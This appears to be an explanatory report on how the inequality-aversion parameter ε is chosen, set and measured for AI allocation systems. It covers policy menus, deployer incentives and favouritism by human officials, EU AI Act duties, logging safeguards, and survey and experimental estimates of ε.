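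A menu of policies still left some users badly served. On a four-legged robot called Ant, the worst-off 30 per cent of users averaged 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.468 for all users. These figures are averages over menus of two, three and five policies.

PREC runs all its policies at once and gives each user the one for her group. This works for exoskeletons because one wearer's settings don't affect another wearer. Calls from health workers are scarce, so a programme has to choose one policy for everybody, and PREC doesn't help with that choice. It uses welfare functions only to evaluate its results, and nobody has to pick an ε. The number of policies still affects who benefits, because a deployer that offers fewer policies to save on testing may merge a small group with a larger one.

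Ease of testing is another reason to prefer a portfolio to a model that takes ε as an input. A regulator can test each of three policies but can't test every value of a continuous input, and good behaviour at ε = 1 and ε = 2 doesn't prove good behaviour at ε = 1.4.

### How the menu limits the choice

A menu gives the ministry a choice that a fixed value would not, but whoever builds the menu decides which options it includes, most obviously by setting the range of ε. A developer who offers only values from 0 to 1 rules out policy B in the three-person example, even if the ministry prefers it.

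The approximation factor, α, is less obvious but can matter just as much. Policy C is the best of the three at every ε from about 0.78 to 2, a range that includes Nash welfare and both of the government values, 1.25 and 1.4. But at α = 0.9 the algorithm leaves C out, because A and B score nearly as well. A ministry with ε = 1 would then pick A from the menu, and the poorest person would get 3 instead of 4. At α = 0.85 the menu shrinks to B alone, since 6 is more than 85 per cent of 7, and even a utilitarian would have to choose B. At α = 0.99, any valid portfolio must include all three.

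The factor α limits how much score a chooser can lose, but not how much the outcomes can differ for a particular person. Kim, Moondra and colleagues treat the choice of α as a trade-off between accuracy and the size of the menu, which is reasonable for an engineer. But that choice can also determine whether anyone considers the policy that would help the person who is worst off.

The candidate policies also limit what a portfolio can offer. In all three portfolio tests, the algorithm chose from ready-made policies and measured its success against the best of them. A portfolio can therefore score 1.000 even if every candidate neglects the same group. In the health test, the people who gave their preferences to the language-model tool, and the tool itself, had shaped the options before ε played any role.

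The designer also decides what counts as one recipient. The disaster test counted each cluster of neighbourhoods as one recipient in the power mean, though the smallest cluster had 36 residents and the largest had 2,782. A high ε then gives the most weight to the worst-off cluster, which may not be where most of the worst-off people live.

A menu makes the choice of value easier to revise than a fixed value does, because a court or ministry can switch to another prepared policy at once. To make that power meaningful, the developer should publish the range, the approximation factor, the candidates and the order of averaging, and show what each group would receive under both the policies it kept and those it left out. The ministry also needs a contractual right to request a policy for a value or group the menu doesn't cover.

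## What happens when deployers or users set it?

An adjustable model or a menu of policies lets a hospital, a lender or an office manager choose ε after training. They often know far more than the developer about the people affected, and some already have a public mandate to decide. But they may profit from a particular value, or know which applicants each value would favour.

### Reasons to choose locally

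The effect of a given ε depends on the income gaps and the available options, which vary from place to place. A housing authority knows its options and can see how wide the gaps are among its applicants, but a developer with customers in many countries can't see those gaps.

Unlike a developer, a public body may also have a right to set ε. Hospitals and housing authorities were rationing beds and flats long before they had AI systems, and they answer to legislatures and courts for how they do it. But their mandate may not allow every value. If a statute requires an authority to house those in greatest need, an official can't reasonably set ε to 0, even if the software permits it.

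Organisations can also have good reasons to set the parameter differently. One charity may exist to help the very poorest, and another to train as many nurses as it can. If the developer set one value for both, they would allocate alike. Letting each charity choose its own value allows it to keep its purpose and lets donors pick between them. Applicants benefit less from this variety if only one charity serves their town.

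### What the chooser stands to gain

Suppose a contractor runs the programme behind policies A and B, and its fee is a tenth of the total income the programme produces. It earns 2.1 under A and 1.8 under B, so an ε above 1.28, which favours B, costs it a seventh of its fee. Even an honest contractor could then find the arguments for 1.25 more convincing than those for 1.4.

The cost to the deployer depends on the fairness rule as well as on how strictly it is applied. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) uses German credit data in an example where a lender wants profit and a social planner compares how well different groups of applicants do. The lender can keep about 98 per cent of its maximum profit if the planner looks only at the worst-off group, but keeps less than 75 per cent if the planner wants no gap between groups. A lender that may choose its own fairness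 rule therefore has a strong financial reason to choose the one that looks only at the worst-off group.

The first rule is equivalent to setting ε to infinity and treating groups as the recipients, so a very high ε can cost a deployer almost nothing. No value of ε reproduces the second rule, which can favour making the better-off group worse off even when nobody gains. A deployer can reach the 98 per cent figure only by using a separate approval rule for each group, which the law may not allow.

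Users can have a stake too. Suppose a manager and two colleagues each want particular days off, and the numbers in policies A and B are the days each person gets. If the manager is one of the two people who would get 9 days, a low ε gives her three more days than equal shares would, while one colleague gets only 3 days. With a general-purpose chatbot, she probably won't see a value for ε. She might ask it to "meet as many requests as possible" or to "make sure nobody does badly", and her choice of words has the effect of setting ε.

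### Picking the value after seeing the names

Someone who can see the cases before setting ε can choose a value that favours a particular person. Suppose an official handles two cases, each with three applicants and a choice between policies A and B. In the first case, the official's friend is one of the two people who would get 9 under A. In the second, the friend is the person who would get 3.

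| How the official sets ε | Friend's income in case 1 | Friend's income in case 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 both times | 9 (policy A) | 3 (policy A) | 12 |
| 1.4 both times | 6 (policy B) | 6 (policy B) | 12 |
| 1.25, then 1.4 | 9 (policy A) | 6 (policy B) | 15 |

The friend gets 12 in total if the official uses either value throughout, but 15 if the official switches between them. Governments have used both values to weight money, so the official could defend each decision separately, and a reviewer who looked at only one case would find nothing wrong.

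Fixing the inequality-aversion parameter, ε, before applications arrive stops an official from choosing it to get a preferred outcome, provided the official can't predict who will apply. A housing authority with a long waiting list knows most of next year's cases, so it would need to keep the same value over many rounds or have someone who can't see the list set it.

### Whose outcomes does the setting change?

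Some users' decisions affect only themselves, and for them the inequality-aversion parameter ε does nothing. With one person, the power mean (x^p)^(1/p) equals x, so every ε ranks the options in the same order. If an assistant is planning one woman's own diet or savings, it therefore doesn't matter who can change ε. A setting that did change her plan would have to represent something else, such as her attitude to risk.

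Other users decide for people who haven't chosen the tool. The manager may have authority over the rota, but it comes from her job, and using the tool doesn't extend it. Her colleagues could reasonably ask her to agree the rule with them before anyone enters a request. Private deployers are in a similar position. A bank may decide, within the law, how to lend its own money, but an applicant who can't borrow elsewhere hasn't consented to the bank's ε.

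A public authority has the strongest claim to set the inequality-aversion parameter ε because of its mandate, but that claim belongs to the institution, not to individual caseworkers. If each caseworker could adjust ε, two households in the same position would be treated differently depending on who handled their files. The authority should set one value and let caseworkers correct the facts about a household.

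The EU's AI Act places duties on deployers, but Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows an exemption for people who use AI in "a purely personal non-professional activity". The exemption depends on the kind of activity, not on who is affected. A man who asks a chatbot to divide his late mother's belongings among his siblings would probably be exempt, though his choice of ε could leave a sister with much less.

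### What the AI Act requires of deployers

Under the Act, the provider is whoever puts a system on the market under its own name, usually the developer. The Act's heaviest duties concern high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists some high-risk uses, including recruitment, managing workers, and certain decisions about access to essential public and private services, such as credit scoring.

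Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because of delays to technical standards and to national arrangements for assessing systems. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, they now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For systems that are high-risk because of the product safety laws in Annex I, such as those covering medical devices, deployers' duties start on 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

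Deployers will then have to follow the provider's instructions for use, as the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out. This gives the provider's documentation legal force over ε. If the instructions allow values from 1 to 2, a deployer that enters 0 breaks its duty even if the software accepts the number. Other duties in Article 26 also bear on the setting:

- People with the necessary competence, training and authority must oversee the system.
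- Input data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as the deployer controls it. For a system that weights people by income, that includes the income records.
- A deployer that has reason to think the system may present a risk, even when it follows the instructions, must tell the provider and the regulator and suspend use.
- Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.
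- For the Annex III uses, the deployer must tell people that a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them.

Someone like the person on 3 would therefore learn that a system was involved, but Article 26 doesn't require the deployer to tell her what inequality-aversion value it used or what she would have received under a different one.

Public bodies and private providers of public services must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use an Annex III system, except for one category of use. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page lists education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of such services, and says that some banks and insurers must do the assessment too. Under the European Commission's *Article 27*, the assessment must identify the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm to them, and what the deployer will do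 if that harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. The deployer must send the results to the regulator and update them when any of these elements changes.

A serious assessment under Article 27 would have to consider the inequality-aversion parameter, ε, since lowering it from 1.4 to 1.25 can halve what the worst-off person gets. But the article doesn't mention settings or require a comparison between values, so an authority could describe the risks in general terms without mentioning ε. The article also doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, even if they help a hospital decide who gets a bed.

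### Does changing ε make the deployer a provider?

The European Commission's *Article 25* page, which includes the 2026 amendments, lists three ways a deployer can take on the provider's much heavier duties. The deployer can put its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modify one, or change the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

It is unsettled whether changing a setting that the provider supplies counts as a substantial modification under the AI Act. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) sets out the Act's definition. The change must not have been foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment, which checks a system against the Act's requirements. It must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose that the provider had assessed.

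If the provider tested a housing system at values of ε from 1 to 2 and recorded the results in its assessment, a move from 1.25 to 1.4 is a planned change, so on the wording of the definition it isn't a substantial modification. A move to 5 is unplanned, but it is a substantial modification only if it also changes the system's intended purpose or affects its compliance with the requirements. The purpose has probably not changed, because the system still allocates housing, so the question would be whether compliance is affected. The requirements include risk management, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. A new ε could change which households get flats without making any prediction less accurate.

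The hardest case is one in which the provider lets others adjust the parameter but its assessment doesn't mention the values they choose. Schnurr describes a similar case, in which a retailer's staff use the vendor's own interface to change the scoring weights for job candidates and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This may change the system's risks even though the code and training data stay the same. He doesn't say whether it counts as a substantial modification, and asks for guidelines that would settle such cases. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing them.

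There are reasonable arguments for and against requiring a full reassessment whenever a customer changes ε. A vendor that lets customers change ε must expect them to do so, and reassessing the system each time would discourage a housing authority from correcting a bad value. But the definition refers to what the assessment foresaw, and a vendor can make ε adjustable without testing the effects. Schnurr suggests that significant changes in bias could be one sign that compliance is affected. On that approach, a new ε would matter legally if it shifted outcomes sharply between, say, ethnic groups, but perhaps not if it only moved flats from middling to very poor households within each group.

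Providers can influence in advance whether a deployer that changes ε becomes the provider. Schnurr points out that they can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment, because its scope determines who must pay for reassessment later. A developer that tests only ε = 1 saves money, but a ministry that later needs ε = 1.4 may then replace the developer as the provider of that particular system.

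The 2026 amendments soften this. Under Article 25, the original provider must give the new provider enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and grant targeted access for testing. The original provider has none of these duties if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. A benefits office that builds an eligibility tool on a general-purpose chatbot, against the vendor's stated terms, may therefore take on all the provider's duties with no right to the vendor's help.

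It is less clear whether casual use makes a company a provider. Schnurr considers personnel staff who use a general assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates but still rank them by hand. He finds this case uncertain and warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary deployers into providers. His paper comes from a think-tank series supported by companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a high threshold, but the question is indeed unsettled. The manager with the rota is in much the same position.

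### Who answers when a setting causes harm?

Suppose a housing authority lowers ε from 1.4 to 1.25, and a household that would have received 6 gets 3. If the provider's instructions allow 1.25 and the system applies the setting correctly, the authority made the decision and should answer for it. The provider could still face criticism for allowing that value.

The provider bears more responsibility if the setting didn't work as described. The penalty in FairDICE, for example, could make a nominal ε of 1 behave like 0.7. A deployer that set 1.4 and got the results expected from 1.2 has been misled, but because it has a duty to monitor the system, it can't ignore signs of the mismatch for long.

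If nobody changed the parameter from its default, the provider and the authority share the responsibility. The provider chose the default, and the authority accepted it for a purpose it understood better than the provider did. If a caseworker changed the value without permission, the authority still has to explain why the caseworker was able to do so.

In other cases no one has changed ε. Schnurr imagines a hospital with four linked systems from different vendors. The first scores each patient's risk before surgery, and a later one helps allocate intensive-care beds. When the first vendor improves its scores for elderly patients, the downstream systems behave differently although nobody has altered them. If the bed system used a fixed ε, the same value would now favour different patients. The first vendor made a planned improvement, the hospital followed its instructions, and the bed system's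 vendor did nothing. Only the hospital can see the whole chain, which is a reason to make it responsible for testing the combined result after each update.

Articles 25, 26 and 27 divide duties between companies, public bodies and regulators, but they do little directly for the household on 3. None of them gives it compensation or a right to have ε reconsidered. The complaints arrangements in a rights assessment might help the household if the authority allows complaints about the rule as well as about the facts of its case.

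### Ranges, defaults and logs

A developer or regulator can let deployers set the parameter and still limit how they set it. Policies A and B show that the common safeguards catch different kinds of abuse.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted range of 1 to 2 | Extreme values, such as 0 | Switching between 1.25 and 1.4 |
| Permitted range of 1.3 to 2 | Any choice of A over B | Nothing here, because whoever set the range has already chosen B |
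| Documented default of 1.4 | Departures that nobody has to explain | A plausible excuse for using 1.25 |
| Log of every change | Unnoticed switching between cases | One well-timed change that the official never reverses |
| Display of consequences | Choosing without knowing the effects | Choosing because of whom a value favours |

A permitted range is the easiest limit to enforce, since the software can refuse any value outside it. But a range wide enough to give deployers or users a real choice also leaves room for favouritism. Because the range's effect depends on the income gaps in the data, whoever sets the range should also state limits on the consequences, such as the largest share of total income that the rule may give up for greater equality.

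A default matters most when deployers are busy or unsure, because many of them will keep it. The documentation should explain why the developer chose it, which outcome measure it assumes, and what kind of population the developer tested it on. A default tested on household incomes in one country is a poor starting point for allocating hospital beds in another.

Logs are the only one of these safeguards that could reveal the friend's 15. Article 26 requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs, if they control them, for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. A housing authority that allocates once a year would need more than six months of logs to compare one round with the next, so the period that suits its system is surely longer. The logs may also record each decision but not the ε behind it. A useful entry would give the old and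 new values, who made the change, the reason, and which cases were open at the time. For a chatbot, it would have to include the wording of the instructions. A log of ε alone would show nothing unusual after the update to the hospital's risk scores, so the log also needs to include the versions of the connected systems.

### Seeing the consequences before choosing

The remaining safeguard is to show people what each option would do before anyone picks one. Gupta and colleagues build their method around this idea. In the lending example it works as follows:

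1. Train a model to predict whether each applicant would repay, then leave that model unchanged.
2. Try many decision rules based on its predictions, such as different cut-offs for approval.
3. For each rule, calculate the lender's expected profit and the average benefit to applicants in each group.
4. Score the groups' benefits by a chosen idea of fairness.
5. Discard every rule for which another does at least as well on both profit and fairness and better on one.
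6. Show the remaining rules to the stakeholders, who decide together which one to use.

The method doesn't require anyone to specify a value of ε. Gupta and colleagues focus on the worst-off group and on the gap between groups, but note that prioritarian rules, which would include intermediate values of ε, also fit the method. A housing authority could use the same steps to show what each household type would receive with ε set to 1, 1.25, 1.4 and 2.

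Showing a wide range of options can also reveal better ones. Gupta and colleagues include rules that approve applicants at random, with a probability that rises with their predicted chance of repayment. Under a strict cut-off of 0.6, an applicant with a score of 0.7 always gets a loan and one with 0.5 never does. Under one of the random rules, the first might have a 73 per cent chance of approval and the second 27 per cent. When the planner wanted to close the gap between groups, such rules often achieved more fairness at the same profit. They rarely helped much when the planner looked only at the worst-off group. Some people will object to deciding loans partly by chance, but seeing the options lets them weigh that objection against the gain.

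The display of options can mislead if the data or assumptions behind it are poor. In a test on hospital records of sepsis patients, the researchers used one rule for all groups and measured fairness by the gap. They scored how much of the space between the worst and ideal results the rules covered. The score was at least 0.97 on the records used to choose the rules, but 0.16 on new ones. A deployer should therefore base the display on cases that it didn't use to build the options. Someone also has to assign numbers to how much a loan, a refusal or a default helps or harms an applicant. Gupta and colleagues say that their numbers aren't meant as ethical prescriptions, and that the broad pattern of results doesn't depend on them. But a lender that understates the harm of a refusal can make a harsh rule look fair.

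A display by group also requires data on who belongs to which group. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council accepted that deployers' actions can cause bias. They also extended to deployers a legal basis for processing sensitive personal data to detect and correct that bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. A deployer could rely on this to check whether a new ε disadvantages an ethnic group, but probably not to explore every possible setting.

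The experiments compare sets of decision rules on five data sets, two of them synthetic. They are good evidence about which trade-offs exist, but they don't test whether seeing those trade-offs would help lenders and applicants choose better or agree more often.

Giving an authority more information about ε can also make its choice less impartial. The display that helps an honest authority understand ε could help an official choose the value that favors a friend. The authority can reduce this problem by showing results for past cases, grouped by household type and without names. It should invite the people affected to see the same display, publish the value it chooses with its reasons, and apply any later change only to applications that arrive afterwards.

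## Can the value be measured instead of chosen?

An authority that doubts its own impartiality might prefer to estimate ε from other people's choices, since every choice between policies rules out some values of ε. Researchers have asked the public to make such choices, and have also tried to infer ε from tax laws and officials' past decisions. Their estimates for money alone range from about 0.1 to more than 3.

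### The same people, two answers

In *Leaky Bucket in the Real World*, Pirttilä and Uusitalo (2007) measured ε in two ways, using a questionnaire mailed to 3,000 randomly chosen Finns aged 18 to 75. Of these, 45 per cent replied.

The first was a version of Okun's leaky bucket. Respondents said whether they would support a higher tax on people with more than €3,300 a month if only part of the money reached people with less than €800. The richer group had about four times the income of the poorer one, so someone with ε = 0.5 would accept a loss of half the money, and someone with ε = 1 would accept a loss of three quarters. Each respondent saw one of four loss rates. Even when €50 of every €100 arrived, 30 per cent supported the tax, 36 per cent opposed it and 34 per cent couldn't say. The median ε among people with an opinion was therefore below 0.5.

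The second question asked respondents to compare two outcomes of national wage talks. In one, a low earner made €1,570 a month, a middle earner €2,340 and a high earner €3,480. These wages matched the real Finnish distribution, though respondents weren't told so. The other outcome had a higher average wage and wider gaps. In the version that would leave someone with ε = 3 indifferent, the low earner lost €30 a month, while the middle earner gained €240 and the high earner €860. In that version, 58 per cent chose the more equal wages and 19 per cent the less equal ones, so the median ε was above 3.

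Of the people who rejected the transfer, 63 per cent chose the more equal wages. Pirttilä and Uusitalo suggest that people may support fair pay but oppose unconditional payments to those who don't work. The wording may also have contributed, because the transfer question mentioned administrative costs and reduced effort, while the less equal wage option opened with the statement that income differences would rise.

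Earlier experiments with students show a similar gap. Pirttilä and Uusitalo cite a leaky-bucket study by Amiel and colleagues that found a median ε between 0.1 and 0.2. They also cite a study by Carlsson and colleagues in which Swedish students chose between income distributions, and the median was between 1 and 2. In the published version of their paper, *A ‘Leaky Bucket’ in the Real World* (2010), they conclude that the estimates depend "dramatically" on the method. A benefits office that moves money between households might reasonably prefer the transfer question, and an employer that sets pay might prefer the wage question. But an authority free to pick its question after seeing the answers could justify almost any value between 0.1 and 3.

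### Life satisfaction behind a veil

Answers about well-being should isolate the moral weight people give to the worse off, unlike answers about money. For *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 UK adults online, with quotas for age, sex and political party, and analysed responses from 297.

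Participants rated the life satisfaction of five imaginary people from 0 to 10. The median ratings were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. The happiest person loved their job, family and sport, and the unhappiest was lonely and physically unable to work. A random half of the participants gave the ratings before making any choices and the rest afterwards, but the order made no systematic difference to the results.

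In the personal gambles, which were set in a medical context, participants chose between a life with a known outcome and a risky alternative that could turn out better or worse. In the societal gambles, they acted as policymakers, choosing between a policy that gave everyone the same life satisfaction and one that left some people better off and others worse off. They chose behind a veil of ignorance, knowing that the policy would affect them but not whether they would gain or lose. The chance of the worse outcome started at 1 in 2 and fell in steps, to as low as 1 in a million, until the participant accepted the risk.

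If someone wavers over a gamble when the chance of the worse outcome is p, a loss counts (1 − p)/p times as much for her as a gain. In every societal gamble between neighbouring lives that did not involve death, the median participant refused a 1 in 5 chance of the worse outcome and accepted a 1 in 10 chance. Cooper and colleagues put the turning point at about 14 per cent, which gives a ratio of 6.1. The ratio for personal gambles was 2.2.

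Averaged over the gambles without death, 79 per cent of participants were averse to personal risk and 87 per cent to societal inequality. The two attitudes were correlated (r = 0.62), but 73 per cent were more averse to inequality than to risk. Under the veil argument, the two aversions should be equal. A developer who estimated ε from people's gambles with their own lives would therefore underestimate it for most of these participants.

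Cooper and colleagues report the ratio of losses to gains, so ε has to be inferred. If we take the ratings at face value and treat 0 as a true zero, a ratio of 6.1 implies an ε of about 3.2 for lives rated 2, 4 and 6, but about 6.9 for lives rated 6, 8 and 10. No single ε fits both median answers, even allowing for the wide steps between the odds. Under a power mean, a two-point drop should matter less, relative to a two-point gain, near the top of the scale than near the bottom, but the median ratio was the same for both sets of lives.

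The researchers also calculated an equally-distributed equivalent for the UK, where average life satisfaction was 7.45. The societal gambles implied that the actual distribution was as good as everyone having 6.53, using the average of participants' utility curves, or 5.69, using the median curve. So a typical participant would give up between 0.9 and 1.8 points of average life satisfaction for equality. This may be partly because people treat tiny risks as larger than they are. A correction based on earlier research shrank the reductions from all the methods, personal and societal, to between 0.30 and 0.74 points. The correction is uncertain because nobody had measured how people weigh probabilities below 1 in 100.

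Cooper and colleagues found no significant link between societal inequality aversion and politics. Its correlation with a left-right scale, which combined five questions about economic and social attitudes, was −0.05, and no party's supporters differed significantly from everyone else. A sample of this size would probably reveal a moderate link but could miss a weak one. The researchers suggest that politics didn't matter because questions about life satisfaction avoid familiar arguments about money, and because participants had no current distribution to defend or attack. The first explanation fits the Finnish results, in which aversion to income inequality did predict opinions on taxes and benefits.

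Despite the agreement across parties, participants did not agree on a value. The ratio of losses to gains was below 1.8 for a quarter of them and above 13.7 for another quarter.

### Separating poor health from poverty

In health surveys, the poorer people are usually also sicker, so a respondent who favours them could be reacting to either disadvantage. A hospital that took ε from such a survey and then added a separate weight for low income might count the concern for poverty twice. In *Aversion to Health Inequality*, Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti (2023) designed an experiment to separate these two motives.

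In each of 26 rounds, 337 UK adults divided a budget among three imaginary people. A person's health, in years of life adjusted for illness, equalled their share of the budget times a multiplier. When the multipliers differed, participants could equalise health only by giving up some of the total. The experiment had three stages:

- In the first ten rounds, participants knew nothing about the recipients except their multipliers.
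- In the next ten, they also saw each recipient's income. The researchers assigned incomes at random, so poorer people were no more likely to have a low multiplier.
- In the last six, they also learned how much of the difference in multipliers was caused by income.

Each division of the budget implies a value of ε. If two people's multipliers differ by a factor of m, the best division leaves their health differing by a factor of m^(1/ε). Suppose one person benefits twice as much as the other from each unit. At ε = 1, the two get equal shares of the budget, and that person has twice the health of the other. At ε = 2, that person has 1.4 times the health, and as ε approaches infinity, the two become equally healthy. Robson and colleagues estimated the ε that best fit the divisions, allowing for random errors.

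Their estimate of ε depended on whether they fitted one value to all the participants or a separate value to each. Fitting a single ε to everyone in the first stage gave 1.39. The individual values had a median of 3.17, with a tenth of participants below 0.73 and a tenth above 104. In the example with a factor of two, the better-placed person would have 1.65 times the other's health at ε = 1.39 and 1.24 times at 3.17.

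The highest estimates sound more extreme than the behaviour they describe. In the same example, someone with ε = 15 leaves a health gap of about 5 per cent and someone with ε = 104 leaves a gap of less than 1 per cent, so a small movement of a slider can change the estimate from 15 to 104. The low end of the estimates is more informative, because no participant maximised total health.

Concern for poverty was weaker. In the pooled estimate, the poorest of the three recipients received 21.5 per cent more weight than the richest, on top of any priority for poor health. About 23 per cent of participants gave the poorest person a significantly larger share of health, 5 per cent favoured the richest, and the rest favoured neither. Learning that low income had caused the disadvantage made no difference on average.

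The sample was younger than the UK population, and Robson and colleagues left out 44 people who had misunderstood much of the task. Those people's aversion to health inequality was not significantly different, so leaving them out probably had little effect on the main estimates.

### Does only the worst-off person count?

Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, asked people in the United States to choose one drink for two hotel guests. Each participant saw 20 tables of scores showing how much each guest would enjoy four drinks. The researchers tested which of four rules best explained the choices: maximise the total, maximise the lower score (maximin, or egalitarian welfare), maximise the higher score, or make the two scores as equal as possible.

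Maximin fitted participants' choices best, whether the decision-maker was a human or a robot and whether the guests were friends or strangers. But when participants imagined being one of the guests, without knowing which, their choices moved towards the highest total. A model fitted to the whole group in that condition gave maximin a weight of 0.52 and the total 0.48. Gates and colleagues suggest that these participants may have treated the task more as a gamble and less as a question of fairness to strangers. *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, a survey by Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), also concludes that people choose differently behind a veil of ignorance than as social planners.

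The result doesn't show that people have an infinite ε, because none of the four rules used a value between 0 and infinity. In the paper's example table, one drink gives the guests 5 and 8 and another gives them 4 and 11. The second drink has the higher total. Maximin favours the first, but so does every ε above about 1.5. Many choices that look like maximin could therefore come from people with a moderate ε.

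The estimates so far differ in what people were dividing as well as in how they answered:

| What people chose | Who chose | Median ε, or nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| How much of a transfer may be lost | Students | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| How much of a transfer may be lost | Finnish public | Below 0.5 |
| Between income distributions | Swedish students | 1 to 2 |
| Between wage distributions | Finnish public | Above 3 |
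| How to divide health resources | UK adults | 3.2 (1.4 if pooled) |
| Between equal and unequal life satisfaction | UK adults | 3.2 to 6.9, depending on the lives compared |
| A drink for two guests | US adults | High, but not a single figure |

The first four rows all concern money, so the difference between money and well-being can't explain the spread among them.

### Working backwards from taxes

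Tax laws have real consequences, unlike answers to a questionnaire. Pirttilä and Uusitalo mention studies that look for the social welfare function that would make a government's actual tax structure the best one available.

One way to measure ε is to infer it from tax law, using the rule for leaky transfers, r^ε = 1/(1 − b). Suppose the people who pay the top rate of tax have five times the income of those who would benefit from a rise (r = 5), and that 60 per cent of the extra money would be lost (b = 0.6). If parliament has judged the rate exactly right, one more transfer must just break even, so 5^ε = 2.5 and ε is about 0.57. But analysts have to estimate the loss, which depends on how taxpayers behave, and a mistake in that estimate distorts the value of ε they attribute to parliament. With a loss of 40 per cent, the same law implies an ε of 0.32, and with a loss of 80 per cent it implies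 1.

A second method assumes that legislators wanted every taxpayer to sacrifice the same amount of utility. It gives

ε = ln(1 − marginal rate) / ln(1 − average rate).

The equal-sacrifice method gives an ε of about 1.6 for someone who pays 20 per cent of her income in tax and 30 per cent on her last pound. It gives about 2.1 for someone who pays 10 per cent overall and 20 per cent on his last pound, so one tax schedule can imply several values. The method also estimates the elasticity of marginal utility, not a moral weight, because equal sacrifice gives the worse off no priority beyond the fact that money matters more to them.

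Both methods assume that the tax schedule reflects a consistent judgement, but it may result from lobbying, coalition deals and old rules that nobody has changed. *The atlas of inequality aversion*, a set of estimates for many countries, lists tax schedules and leaky-bucket experiments among the main sources of data on ε. It also quotes an earlier assessment that there is "little consensus" on how to estimate ε.

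### Learning the value from one official's decisions

Pardeshi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a single decision-maker, such as a health official who opened and closed schools during the Covid-19 pandemic. In their method for comparing pairs of options, the analyst:

1. estimates how good each option was for each person affected;
2. records which option in each pair the official preferred;
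3. tries many values of p, where p = 1 − ε, and for each one finds the weights on individual people that best explain the decisions;
4. keeps the value of p that explains them best.

The method allows for mistakes by the official and assumes they are more likely when two options have similar scores. It estimates the official's error rate, p and the weights together.

Two decisions can narrow the range of ε considerably. An official who picks policy B (6 each) over policy A (9, 9 and 3) has an ε above 1.28. If she also picks policy C (8, 8 and 4) over B, her ε is between 1.28 and 2. Pardeshi and colleagues prove that, when the weights on individuals are known, the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of people affected. When the weights are unknown, the number of comparisons can grow slightly faster than the number of people, which could make the method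 impractical for a whole country.

Pardeshi and colleagues tested the method with data from a US non-profit organisation that delivers donated food. An earlier project had estimated how 18 stakeholders, including donors, volunteers and staff, valued different recipient organisations. But the researchers generated the decisions themselves, using p = 2.72 in one test and −1.62 in another, which correspond to ε = −1.72 and 2.62. The method came closer to the true values as the number of decisions rose and the noise fell. Estimates were less stable in the test with ε = 2.62, and the researchers suggest that changes in p affect predictions less when p is negative. If so, ε is hardest to measure when concern for the worst off is strong, as the highest estimates in the health experiment also suggest.

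These tests show that the method can recover a power mean from someone who follows one. They give no evidence that real officials do.

### What a copied value inherits

Pardeshi and colleagues suggest using a learned function to understand an official's priorities or to imitate a successful official in new decisions. Imitation is riskier because it would also reproduce whatever else shaped the official's decisions.

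First, errors in the assumed utilities would carry over into the estimate of ε. Suppose the analyst left out the free school meal from the earlier example, so that every outcome should be one unit higher. The official's two decisions then imply an ε between about 1.5 and 2.4 instead of between 1.28 and 2. A system that used 1.4, a value from the mistaken range, would make the first decision differently from the official it was meant to imitate.

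The method can't distinguish political bargains from moral convictions. If the official chose B because a coalition partner represented the person on 3, the method would still give an ε above 1.28. A system that used this value would keep making choices based on the bargain after the coalition had ended.

Bias in past decisions could be harder to see. Suppose an official picks B when the person on 3 belongs to her own ethnic group and A otherwise. No single ε explains both choices. If the analyst gives everyone equal weight, the method treats some decisions as mistakes, which hides the discrimination. If the method learns the weights instead, members of the favoured group should get higher ones. Those weights would help an auditor, but a system that copied them along with ε would discriminate too.

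Pardeshi and colleagues acknowledge that imitation raises ethical questions if the model is wrong, but think that restricting it to power means reduces the risk. The restriction excludes some strange rules, but it can't separate an official's convictions from her other motives. Deciding which officials were successful also requires a value for ε, as does any appeal to good results.

### Can choices show what is right?

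Every comparison of policies uses some value of ε, even if nobody mentions it. A government that ranks policies by average life satisfaction, for example, has set ε to 0. Cooper and colleagues would rather measure ε by asking the public than leave it to convention. They are also wary of correcting the answers for supposed biases, because it is a bold claim that a researcher's model describes voters' preferences better than the voters' own answers do. On this view, if 87 per cent of people would give up some average well-being for equality, an analyst's preference for averages shouldn't override theirs.

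Critics reply that people's choices reflect more than their values. A Finnish respondent's answer on taxes may depend on whether she would pay or receive the transfer, and the more equal wages may have appealed to people partly because they looked familiar. Choices behind a veil of ignorance reflect attitudes to risk as well as to inequality. Even a perfect measure of moral opinion would show only what people believe. Schokkaert and Tarroux report that a large fraction of participants reject the Pigou–Dalton transfer principle, which every ε from 0 upwards satisfies. Asking more people wouldn't settle whether the principle is wrong or those participants are.

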